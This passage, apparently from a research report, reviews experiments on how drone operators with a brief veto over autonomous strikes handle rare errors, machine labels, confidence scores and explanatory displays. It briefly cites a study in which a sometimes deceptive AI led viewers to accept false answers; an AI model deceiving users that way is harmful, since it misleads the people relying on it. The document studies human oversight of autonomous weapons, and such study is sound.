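|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks that proceed | 2 | 5 or 6 |
| Needless vetoes | 99 | 13 |

An exercise full of deliberate errors would overstate how many wrong attacks the operator will stop in the field.

The shift may be reasonable, because when problems are rare, any given suspicion is more likely to be a false alarm and should require stronger evidence. In this example, the shift prevents about 86 needless vetoes and lets through between three and four more wrong attacks. It does more harm than good only if a force considers one wrong attack worse than about 25 needless vetoes. Many people would surely set that number far higher when the wrong attack kills a family, but the operator's threshold may shift regardless of the force's policy.

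Each kind of error is rarer than errors overall, so an operator may seldom see any particular one. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that players of a baggage-screening game became much worse at detecting items as those items became less frequent. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If 1 announcement in 100 is wrong and the errors divide evenly among ten kinds, such as ambulances, decoys and trucks beside occupied houses, each kind appears only 0.1% of the time. The game's percentages may not carry over to operators, because missing an item in a game has no serious consequences.

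Boredom may be part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls on their own computers, and asked after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence for a shifted threshold, because people who stop paying attention should also become worse at telling targets from non-targets. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Shorter shifts might help an operator whose mind wanders, but would do less for one who is alert and has learned to expect attacks to be sound.

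### Trained viewers and possible remedies

Most of this evidence comes from students, paid volunteers and people online. Caruso and colleagues also found studies of radiologists and airport security officers, and the shift in these professionals did not differ reliably from that in novices. Nor did they find a reliable difference between tasks with no time limit, limits of 8 to 12 seconds and limits under 6 seconds. But they caution that tasks with strict limits are often easier in other ways, such as having fewer objects to search.

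Radiologists miss up to 30% of targets and baggage screeners up to 95%, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. These figures come from separate tests and don't isolate the effect of targets being rare. Experts who screen images normally keep each one on the screen until they choose to move on, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, but an operator with a veto can't do that.

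None of these experiments tested military image analysts. Training probably teaches analysts where to look, so they may get more out of six fixations than a student would. But training can't supply detail that the image lacks, and the results for other professionals give little reason to think analysts are immune to the effect of rarity.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one raised detection of rare targets. That attempt mixed in short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right, but it also increased false alarms.

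A simpler remedy is to let people correct their last answer. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people often miss rare targets because they respond too quickly, and showed that many catch their own mistakes when they can go back. An operator who dismisses an announcement after 4 seconds could also catch a mistake, provided that the picture and the veto button stay on the screen until the window closes. This has no drawback when only one drone is attacking. With several announcements waiting, the operator would probably already be looking at the next one.

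Another option is to insert test cases with known problems and tell people afterwards whether they caught them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that this reduced misses in a search for letters, but the benefit depended on how often the test cases contained the same letter as the real target. Similarly, fake announcements that showed ambulances might do little to help operators notice families beside a truck. A force would have to vary the fakes widely and keep them out of busy periods, when a test could take up time the operator needed to review a real attack.

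## Experiments on displayed recommendations and confidence

An operator rarely judges the picture alone, because the announcement also includes the software's conclusion, such as "Military truck 95%". Experiments on machine advice measure how much such conclusions sway people, and whether displaying confidence helps them reject the wrong ones. In the two experiments closest to targeting, people gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator sees the software's conclusion before deciding.

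### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that put 135 students in the role of a drone operator. On each of 12 trials, the student saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its own answer, and the student answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but the students didn't know that its answers were random.

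When the robot disagreed, the students reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In a second experiment, with 423 adults online, participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the machine disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's humanlike manner explains little of this, since participants still reversed 65.1% of the time when the machine's answer appeared only in a text box, the version most like an announcement.

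The robot's answers changed students' confidence, even though they were random and gave students no reason to feel more or less sure. Students who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Their accuracy could have changed by at most 1.2 points, because students kept 98.8% of their answers on those trials. Students who kept their answer after the robot disagreed became about 9 points less confident.

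The students were not necessarily careless. Someone who is right 72% of the time, and believes the robot is right 80% of the time, should side with the robot when they disagree. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. They were wrong about the robot's accuracy, but they had little chance of discovering this because nobody told them which answers were right. The rate of disagreement was a faint clue, since the robot disagreed with them on six trials in 12, and a person and a robot with accuracies of 72% and 80% would disagree on four or five if their errors were independent. Operators who never learn whether past strikes were right would be in much the same position.

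Holbrook and colleagues caution that they did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets. It mostly tests memory, because the symbol had disappeared by the time the advice came and participants could not recover it by looking at the photograph. An operator who still has the picture on the screen can at least look for a red cross. The task also had no deadline.

### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

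In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used a task that people could check. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

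On the easier trials, where people could see enough to work out the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of cases and the public in 45.1%. If these figures are taken at face value, the cadets were less prone than the public to automation bias but about equally prone to algorithm aversion.

Both pairs of figures appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The cadets' figures rest on 516 trials, close to the 524 or so expected if 236 people each did five easier trials and four-ninths of those trials came with AI advice. Since about half the advice was wrong, people given wrong advice followed it at roughly twice the headline rates. Kahn and colleagues estimate the rates for wrong-advice trials alone at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting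 for practice scores, age and other differences.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figures for rejecting right advice. If about half the advice was right, 44.4% of all trials is nearly 90% of the trials with right advice. People who could see the answer are unlikely to have rejected it that often. The count probably includes everyone whose first answer already matched the advice and so had nothing to change, which makes it weak evidence of algorithm aversion. Someone whose first answer was wrong and matched wrong advice also seems to count as having correctly rejected that advice, whereas a drone operator who shares the drone's mistake lets the attack proceed.

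As a rough estimate, if exactly half of the advice was right, the public changed to a right answer about 78 times and to a wrong one 143 times, so the advice made them less accurate. The cadets' counts, about 29 and 20, are too close to show whether the advice helped or hurt, because the real split between right and wrong advice may not have been exactly even.

In this experiment, "confidence" meant a description of the adviser's training. A high-confidence adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and a low-confidence one was still undergoing them. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases with the high-confidence adviser and 4.6% with the low-confidence one, while the public changed theirs about equally often with both. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets respond to good reasons for confidence. But the description had no bearing on whether the advice was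 right, so following the high-confidence adviser more often could not have helped cadets tell right advice from wrong, though it would be a sensible habit with a real system.

The comparison between the two groups has weaknesses too. Researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI use grew a lot in between. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% right in practice against 52% for the public, which is close to chance. The difference in following wrong advice remained after adjustment for practice scores, but training in AI is only one of several possible reasons. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, because people who got no recommendation had no chance to revise their answer.

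*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the full survey of 9,000 adults from which the public sample came. When the adviser was an AI, the high-confidence description made people only 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer. The chance of switching varied more with people's familiarity with AI. It was an estimated 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more inclined to follow a classifier, although the survey compared different people rather than following anyone through training. It also measured switching, not accuracy, and because the advice was right half the time, a switch could be an improvement.

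### Why the two results are so far apart

People reversed 58% to 67% of their answers in one pair of experiments and followed wrong advice in well under a fifth of cases in the other pair. Several differences in design could contribute to this gap.

| | Holbrook and colleagues | Kahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the answer | A symbol that had disappeared | Visible features and a guide to compare them with |
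| Feedback before the main task | None on accuracy | Five practice rounds with feedback on each answer |
| Time for the first answer | Unlimited | 10 or 7 seconds |
| What the main figure counts | Only trials where the machine disagreed | All easier trials with AI advice |

The difference in counting accounts for part of the gap. If the public's first answer was right on 65% of the easier trials, wrong advice would have contradicted them on 65% of the trials where it appeared. They followed wrong advice on 18.2% of all the trials where it appeared, so they would have given way in 28% of disagreements. That is still less than half the rate in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments.

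Military training can't explain the rest, because the untrained public also gave way much less often than Holbrook and colleagues' participants. Time pressure can't explain it either, because it should have made people rely on the advice more. The most likely explanation is that Holbrook and colleagues' participants couldn't check the answer, while the others could. This fits Holbrook and colleagues' data, in which students who reversed their answer had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who held firm.

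The quality of the picture in an announcement therefore partly determines how much the label will sway the operator. If the picture is too coarse to show the company name on a lorry, the operator has little to weigh against "Military truck 95%" and is closer to the students who were trying to remember a symbol. An operator who can read the name is closer to the people who had the aircraft guide.

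Neither set of percentages predicts how often a real operator would give way, because the advice in both experiments was no better than chance, and a force would presumably field a classifier that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Real operators might therefore do worse than the cadets on the few announcements that are wrong.

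### Confidence that changes during the task

A confidence score can help when it is updated as the situation changes and people have something else to compare it with. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped the pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft during 28 approaches. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall. The other half also saw a continually updated score of the system's confidence in its current performance.

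Pilots with the updated score had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. This is better evidence that the display helped than most of the later studies provide, because it measures stalls rather than how pilots felt about the display. The reversals are the closest result here to a test of how pilots handle wrong advice, since a failed response suggests that the diagnosis behind it may have been wrong.

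The aircraft's behaviour gave the pilots independent evidence of whether their response was working, and they could change that response after acting. An operator with a veto gets no such evidence before the strike and can't undo the strike afterwards.

An updated score could still be useful within the 12 seconds. Suppose the classifier's score falls from 95% at the announcement to 70% four seconds later, because the drone has flown closer and can see the side of the truck. An operator who was watching would have good reason to look again. One who accepted the attack after 3 seconds and moved on to another drone would miss the change, unless the display drew attention to it or the software stopped the countdown.

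### Describing a state or giving a command

Another flight-simulator experiment on icing compared two ways of presenting a machine's advice. A status display shows the pilot what is happening, such as where ice has formed, and a command display shows what to do about it. Twenty-seven pilots, nine with each display and nine with neither, flew 20 simulated approaches. The experimenters varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing was, when it began and whether the autopilot was on.

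Accurate information improved the pilots' handling of the ice with either display. When the information was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than pilots with no aid. Wrong information hurt performance especially with command displays and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. The groups were small, but status displays seem preferable whenever an aid can be wrong.

A simple calculation shows how this preference depends on the error rate. If a display improves performance by b when it is right and worsens it by c when it is wrong, it helps on average only while

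error rate < b ÷ (b + c)

Suppose either display gains 10 points when it is right, but a wrong status display loses 10 points and a wrong command display loses 30. The status display then helps if it is wrong less than half the time, and the command display helps only if it is wrong less than a quarter of the time. An announcement with a 5% error rate would help in either form.

Average benefit is a poor basis for choosing a veto display, though, for the same reason that overall accuracy is. A force that cares much more about wrong attacks than about needless vetoes should choose the display that worsens decisions less when its recommendation is wrong, even if it helps less on average.

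Most of the invented display reports status, but some lines come close to commands. "Rules check passed" describes a test that software has run, but an operator can easily read it as "this attack is permitted". "Attacking in 12 seconds" is even closer to a command because it presents the decision as already made. "Building 40 m, danger radius 33 m" leaves the operator to draw the conclusion. A wrong status can still mislead, as the pilots' results show, and a false "military truck" label would be dangerous even if worded neutrally.

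### Confidence scores in recent experiments

Later experiments have tested confidence scores on many kinds of tasks. In most of them, the scores changed what people accepted or how sure they felt, but improved their decisions less reliably.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was right 81% of the time. When the AI's highest confidence score was below 90%, the clinicians trusted its suggestion less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no score, and their accuracy did not measurably improve. Scores of 90% or more were associated with accuracy about 1.5 points lower. Rezaeian and colleagues attribute this to overreliance, but high scores did not significantly raise trust or agreement. The clinicians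 also saw the versions of the AI in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison.

For a single decision, a high score may reassure people more than correct advice does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which the AI's stated certainty affected their own confidence more than the correctness of its advice did. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of remaining variation that a factor explains, was 0.12 for certainty and 0.03 for correctness. The shifts were small. Among people who saw no explanations, average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.88 when the AI's stated certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low.

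Confidence scores often fail to improve decisions partly because people and machines find the same cases hard. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people sensibly accepted more recommendations with high scores than with low ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure. A drone operator could have the same problem in fog, when a falling score prompts a closer look but the image is too unclear for the operator as well.

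Wording has a similar weakness. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes an experiment in which hedged answers made people less confident and less willing to accept the answers, but no more accurate. Hedging therefore fails to support judgment, as a reassuring display does, though it lowers acceptance instead of raising it. If "possible military truck" led operators to veto more attacks of both kinds, right and wrong, it would stop some wrong ones, but the operators would be no better at telling which were wrong.

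In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence was not a strong predictor of whether people switched to its answer, but the paper also cites medical research in which confidence scores improved diagnostic accuracy. The comparison of decimals and traffic lights by Markus and colleagues can't show whether displaying confidence has an effect, because every participant saw it in one form or the other.

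Making the score more accurate doesn't necessarily change behaviour either. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed 150 people forecasts of rain and 175 people forecasts of whether borrowers would repay a loan. Calibration cut the average error of the rain probabilities from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8. People did not report more trust in the calibrated forecasts or follow them more closely in their decisions. With only 30 or 35 people for each version, the study could have missed a modest effect. If people follow a number equally closely whether or not it is accurate, it is still better to give them an accurate one.

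Decisions did follow the forecasts more closely when Nizri and colleagues also corrected for the way people perceive probabilities. They used a formula from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks:

perceived probability = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.71

By this formula, a stated 95% feels like about 86%. For people to perceive 95%, the display would have to show roughly 99%.

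This could lead to needless vetoes. With the earlier threshold of a 10% chance of error, operators should accept a classification that is 95% likely to be correct, but an operator who perceives the 95% as 86% would veto it. Showing 99% might prevent that veto, but it would overstate the probability that the classifier is right and make people follow the machine more closely when it is wrong. Nizri and colleagues measured how well decisions matched the forecasts, and people in the rain task had no other information, so that result doesn't show whether people would depart from a forecast when they had reason to.

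Many of these experiments compare people who have advice with people who have none. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. But the AI's accuracy was about 76%, so people who could overrule it did much worse than it would have alone. The drone will act on its own conclusion unless vetoed, so the fair comparison is between the drone alone and the drone with an operator. A display can make the operator more accurate and still leave the pair worse than the drone alone, although a force might accept that if the operator prevented the worst strikes.

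Asking operators whether they trust the display would not show how much they rely on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors. In that study, people's reported trust fell more than their reliance did. Operators might likewise say after a mistaken strike that they no longer trust the classifier, but still allow its attacks to proceed.

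### When the advice comes first and silence means consent

In the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues and by Kahn and colleagues, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so any disagreement warned them that at least one answer was wrong. An announcement doesn't provide this warning, because the operator reads "military truck" before or while forming a view. A conflict arises only if they look at the picture and see something that doesn't fit.

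*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) offers some evidence on how people treat an AI's claims about things they have not seen. Participants answered questions about videos with help from an AI that was sometimes deceptive. Those who had not watched the relevant part mostly accepted its false answers, and their accuracy fell while their confidence did not. An operator who was watching another drone when an announcement arrives is in a similar position, although they do get a picture.

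A veto of a wrong attack requires several things to go right in turn:

share of wrong attacks vetoed = P(examines the picture) × P(notices the problem) × P(trusts their own view over the label) × P(vetoes in time)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The experiments that gave advice after a first answer mainly measure the third, the probability that people trust their own view. Suppose, using invented figures for the other three, that an operator examines the picture for 60% of announcements, notices 70% of the problems in those pictures, and presses the button in time in 95% of cases. If they trust their own view 90% of the time, which is probably close to the cadets' rate, they veto 36% of wrong attacks. If they trust it 42% of the time, like Holbrook and colleagues' students, they veto 17%. Even if they always trusted it, they would veto only 40%. A low rate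 of following wrong advice in an experiment therefore doesn't imply a high rate of vetoes.

The experiments also required a final answer on every trial. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had to choose between firing and withdrawing, and they were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. They seem to have been reluctant to kill, even in a simulation. That reluctance can stop an attack under management by consent, but under management by exception the operator must act on it. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action, so an operator may also feel less responsible for a strike they failed to stop.

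When an attack goes ahead unless the operator objects, a low confidence score can make a careful operator too slow to stop it. The clinicians took longer over images with low scores, which does no harm when nothing is decided until they answer, but an operator who slows down uses up the veto window. In the earlier example, a busy operator had 5 seconds to read the announcement and look at the picture. If a score of 91% makes them want 7 seconds, the window closes while they are still looking, and the attack that worried them most goes ahead. The extra care would help only if a low score also lengthened the window or made the drone wait for approval.

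## Experiments on explanations and extra detail

A confidence score doesn't show what the classification is based on, so the operator has little to check. Some designers add explanations, hoping that people who can follow the machine's reasoning will notice its errors. Researchers have tested this mostly with students supervising simulated uncrewed vehicles, in one case with only 12 seconds for each decision. Extra detail usually helped people accept good advice, but it much less often helped them reject bad advice, which a veto requires.

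### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues set out in a 2014 report for the US Army Research Laboratory. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises the model's three levels of transparency. At Level 1, a display shows the machine's goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind them, and Level 3 covers the outcomes the machine expects and how uncertain they are. A Level 3 display normally includes the information from the first two levels.

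The invented announcement might read as follows at each level, at four words a second.

| Level | Text that this level adds | Total words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: what | "Drone 7 attacking military truck in 12 seconds. Order: stop supplies reaching the bridge." | 14 | 3.5 s |
| 2: why | "Canvas cover and six wheels match military truck. 10 m inside permitted area. No listed site within 100 m." | 33 | 8 s |
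| 3: what to expect | "Truck destroyed. Building 40 m, danger radius 33 m, occupancy unknown. Label wrong 3 times in 10 here." | 51 | 13 s |

The full text takes longer to read than the veto window lasts, and the operator still has to look at the picture. Level 1 is quick to read but gives the operator only the label to check.

The line about the canvas cover and wheels would be the hardest to get right. A neural network doesn't store reasons in that form, so other software would have to write the description, which could be plausible but have little to do with how the network reached its score. The lines about distances are safer because they report comparisons the software actually made.

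### What extra detail did for people choosing vehicles

Much of the evidence comes from several versions of one task used by researchers at the University of Western Australia. Participants see a map with two uncrewed vehicles and choose the better one for a mission. They weigh travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot each vehicle, and adjust for conditions along the route such as rain or traffic. Software recommends one of the two vehicles, but its advice is wrong in roughly a fifth of missions because it has missed one of those conditions or miscalculated its effect.

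With low transparency, the display shows how much importance the software gave each factor. With high transparency, it adds bar charts of the software's calculations. If the software ignored the rain, the rain symbol appears on the map but not in the chart, so a careful participant can catch the mistake. An operator would face a similar problem if the drone's checks had overlooked a building visible in the picture.

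In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, half at each level of transparency, and had up to 25 seconds per mission. The software's advice was right 75% of the time. With high transparency, students accepted more of the right advice, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice.

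*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the group's experiments and found the same pattern. On average, people got better at telling right advice from wrong, as measured by d′, but only because they accepted more of the right advice. They also became more inclined to agree with the software in general.

In one of the six experiments, students accepted 88% of the correct advice with low transparency and 92% with high. Suppose an operator similarly vetoed 12% of correct attacks with the low-transparency display and 8% with the high-transparency one, but stopped 70% of wrong attacks with either.

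| Per 1,000 announcements, 50 of them wrong | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Needless vetoes | 114 | 76 |
| Wrong attacks that proceed | 15 | 15 |
| d′ | 1.70 | 1.93 |

By the d′ test, the fuller display supports judgment, and a force whose nervous operators were vetoing sound attacks would value it. But it does not make the people near the target safer. Under management by exception, every sound attack already goes ahead if the operator does nothing, so the operator's main contribution is to stop the wrong ones. The table may even overstate the fuller display's benefit. In the experiment that supplied the 88% and 92%, participants rejected wrong advice slightly less often with high transparency, and d′ did not reliably change.

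Other experiments have given both better and worse results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes a study in which people given more transparency accepted more correct advice and rejected more incorrect advice. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) found that people managing several vehicles performed better with more transparency, without responding more slowly. Mercado's group and, later, Stowers and colleagues also displayed uncertainty about the surroundings, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that such information can raise acceptance of correct advice. It also cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at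 rejecting incorrect advice.

The software's reliability may explain some of the disagreement. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an earlier experiment in which high transparency helped people reject wrong advice from software they knew to be less reliable, but not from highly reliable software. People probably examine an explanation closely only when they expect to find a mistake in it. If so, explanations in an announcement would be less likely to help a human catch the mistakes of a classifier that is usually right.

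*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* tested explanations on a task closer to targeting, in which people gathered evidence step by step to work out which ship was hostile. An automated aid cut the average number of steps from about 20 to 16 and made people more accurate. Adding an explanation of the aid's advice did not change their accuracy and had no reliable effect on the number of steps.

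In the vehicle task, participants could see all the raw information on the map and do the calculation themselves, even with low transparency, but an operator who sees only "Civilian harm: low" can't work out the danger radius from the picture. Showing the radius might therefore help operators reject wrong attacks more than the bar charts helped participants reject wrong advice, though the students' results are a reason not to assume so.

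### Twenty-five seconds against twelve

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether a fuller display makes up for a lack of time. Participants did the vehicle task and had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the software's advice. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. High transparency improved accuracy and raised trust and perceived usability, but it did not reduce the harm caused by having less time.

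As an invented example, suppose that people with low transparency have a d′ of 2.0 with 25 seconds and 1.5 with 12. If high transparency adds 0.3 in both cases, they score 2.3 and 1.8. The fuller display helps at either speed, but the shorter time still lowers the score by 0.5, so someone with a full explanation and 12 seconds does worse than someone with little explanation and 25. If the display had made up for the lost time, the high-transparency scores would have been closer together, such as 2.3 and 2.1.

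*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that transparency helped people more in accepting right advice than in rejecting wrong advice, and that people also became more biased towards agreeing. So even this study, the closest test of a short window, gives little reason to expect that a fuller announcement would stop more wrong attacks.

The 12 seconds in this experiment also gave participants more time to read and look than a 12-second veto window would, because they had no radio delay and were not busy with another drone. Under the earlier assumptions, delays and the decision take up 2.5 seconds for an operator who is already watching the drone and 7 seconds for a busy one. To have a full 12 seconds for reading and looking, the operator already watching would need a 14.5-second window and the busy one would need 19 seconds.

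Tatasciore and colleagues report that, in earlier work, high transparency also failed to make up for the performance lost to doing a second task at the same time. A busy operator has both a second task and little time, with only 5 seconds to read and look. None of these experiments tested so short a time, but accuracy was lower with 12 seconds than with 25, and it is hard to see why it would recover with 5.

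A veto may be an easier decision than choosing a vehicle, which takes arithmetic, because an operator can recognise a crowded market at a glance. Twelve seconds may be plenty for errors that are obvious in the picture. But the vehicle task is a fair guide for errors that depend on comparing a distance with a danger radius, or a map with a picture. For those errors, a designer who has to choose between explaining more and lengthening the window should lengthen the window.

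### What detail costs in seconds

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) measured how long people take when they have plenty of time. The 142 students had up to 60 seconds for each mission. One group saw no extra information, the second saw the software's final scores for each vehicle, and the third also saw how the software had calculated those scores. Every student did half the missions with a recommendation and half without.

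| What the display showed | Average time for a correct decision |
|---|---|
| No extra information | 14.2 s |
| Final scores | 19.9 s |
| Final scores and how the software calculated them | 15.7 s |

The fullest display added 1.5 seconds, while the middle one added 5.7. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that simple symbols made the fullest display quick to read. People who saw only a final score may have had to redo the calculation to check it. A partly explained verdict can therefore take longer to check than a fully explained one, and the number of items on a display does not reliably predict how long people will need.

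Even 1.5 seconds would be almost a third of the busy operator's 5 seconds. The result does suggest drawing the facts instead of writing them. If the display drew the danger radius as a circle on the picture, the operator could see whether it reached the building without comparing 33 with 40. But none of the vehicle experiments tested such a circle, which could hide part of the scene or make an uncertain radius look exact.

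Practice also affects how much a fuller display helps. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students did three blocks of 50 missions with different displays. The fuller display gave no advantage in the first block, but by the last block students who had it were more accurate and faster than those with the low-transparency version. If a force changed its announcement format with every software update, its operators might never get enough practice to benefit.

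### Whether a warning of low confidence makes people look harder

Level 3 includes uncertainty, and one hope is that a label showing doubt will prompt people to consult the explanation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this by telling 67 of its 131 students whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students knew that the labels meant 90% and 60% respectively.

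The labels made no overall difference to accuracy. When the software was only somewhat confident, students rejected more advice, both wrong and right, and took longer. Their d′ did not reliably change, even when they could consult the full bar charts, so they seem to have become more suspicious of the advice but no better at telling when it was wrong.

This result also suggests that McGuirl and Sarter's icing display may have succeeded partly because its low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots could do better by doing the opposite, and some reported doing so. Among the students, even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, and rejecting it without finding an error was usually a mistake. Most of a classifier's announcements would be closer to the students' case. An announcement marked "wrong 3 times in 10" gives the operator good reason to look at the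 picture, but a veto based on that figure alone would be needless 7 times in 10.

### Judging before the label appears

Another approach makes people think before the AI's answer can influence them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind in 2021 and called them cognitive forcing. One design asked people for their own decision before showing them the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most.

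Gegoff and colleagues went further and showed their students no recommendation in half of the missions. Without one, students were slightly better at noticing that the software's information was wrong (94% against 93%), probably because they examined it more closely. But they chose the right vehicle in only 85% of missions, compared with 89% when they saw the recommendation, and they took 1.3 seconds longer. The software's recommendations were right 82.5% of the time, so people and software together did better than either alone, and hiding the label throughout would lose that advantage.

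Showing the label late might keep the benefit of both, but committing to an answer first offers limited protection. In the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues and by Kahn and colleagues, many participants abandoned correct answers they had already given. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so the figures don't show how much worse people would have done in that order.

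In an announcement, the display could show the picture alone for 2 seconds and then add the text. This adds no time if the operator would have spent those 2 seconds on the picture anyway. Asking the operator for an answer, such as "military" or "not sure", would take perhaps another 0.7 seconds, the time allowed earlier for deciding and pressing a button. That would leave the busy operator with 4.3 seconds instead of 5.

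The designer would then have to choose what happens if the operator gives no first answer. If the attack proceeds anyway, the operators who most need the prompt can ignore it. If the drone waits, the attack depends on somebody having looked at the picture, which is much closer to management by consent. Either way, the first answer would record whether the operator had judged the target independently.

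### Highlights on the picture

Software can colour the parts of an image that most affected the classifier's label. The vehicle experiments didn't test this. The closest feature they had was a green border in the bar charts, around the bar of the vehicle that the software rated better on each factor. When the software was wrong, the border could be around the wrong bar.

A highlight shows which part of the image influenced the classifier's label, but not how. If it covers the front of a truck, the operator learns that the front influenced the label, which would probably be true of both an army truck and a farmer's. A highlight is more informative when it falls somewhere unexpected. If most of it is on a tank parked nearby, the label may depend on the tank, which gives the operator a specific reason to doubt the label.

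But colour attracts the eye, and the busy operator has time for only six to eight fixations. A bright patch on the truck could use up several of them, leaving fewer for the building and the people around it. A fair test would therefore include two kinds of error, a misidentified vehicle and a correctly identified one with civilians close by. Highlights could plausibly help operators catch the first kind but make them more likely to miss the second, so an experiment with only misidentified vehicles would not detect the harm.

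### What users ask for

Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed systems about the work of a future supervisor of many vehicles and what they expected of future automation. They deliberately avoided relying on which displays the experts liked. They concluded that existing displays don't meet even today's needs.

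Their reason comes from research on what Smallman and St. John call naive realism, a misplaced faith in realistic displays. People tend to prefer displays that look like the real world, even when a simpler one would suit the task better. An operator might ask for sharp, full-colour video but do better with two marked stills. Cook and Smallman found that people experienced in the field still have this preference, so experts are a poor source on display formats even though they are a good source on their work.

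Swarm interfaces raise the same difficulty. In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming* (2021), Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues showed 100 people two 35-second videos of a swarm of 50 drones. The first showed each drone as a dot, and the second was a heat map of where the drones were concentrated. Of the 100 people, 72 preferred the heat map for time-critical situations, and 74 preferred the dots for detecting errors in the swarm.

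An operator with a veto has to detect errors when time is critical, so these preferences conflict. They are also weak evidence about either display, because nobody in this part of the study had to find an error or act under time pressure, and everyone saw the heat map second, which may have affected the ratings.

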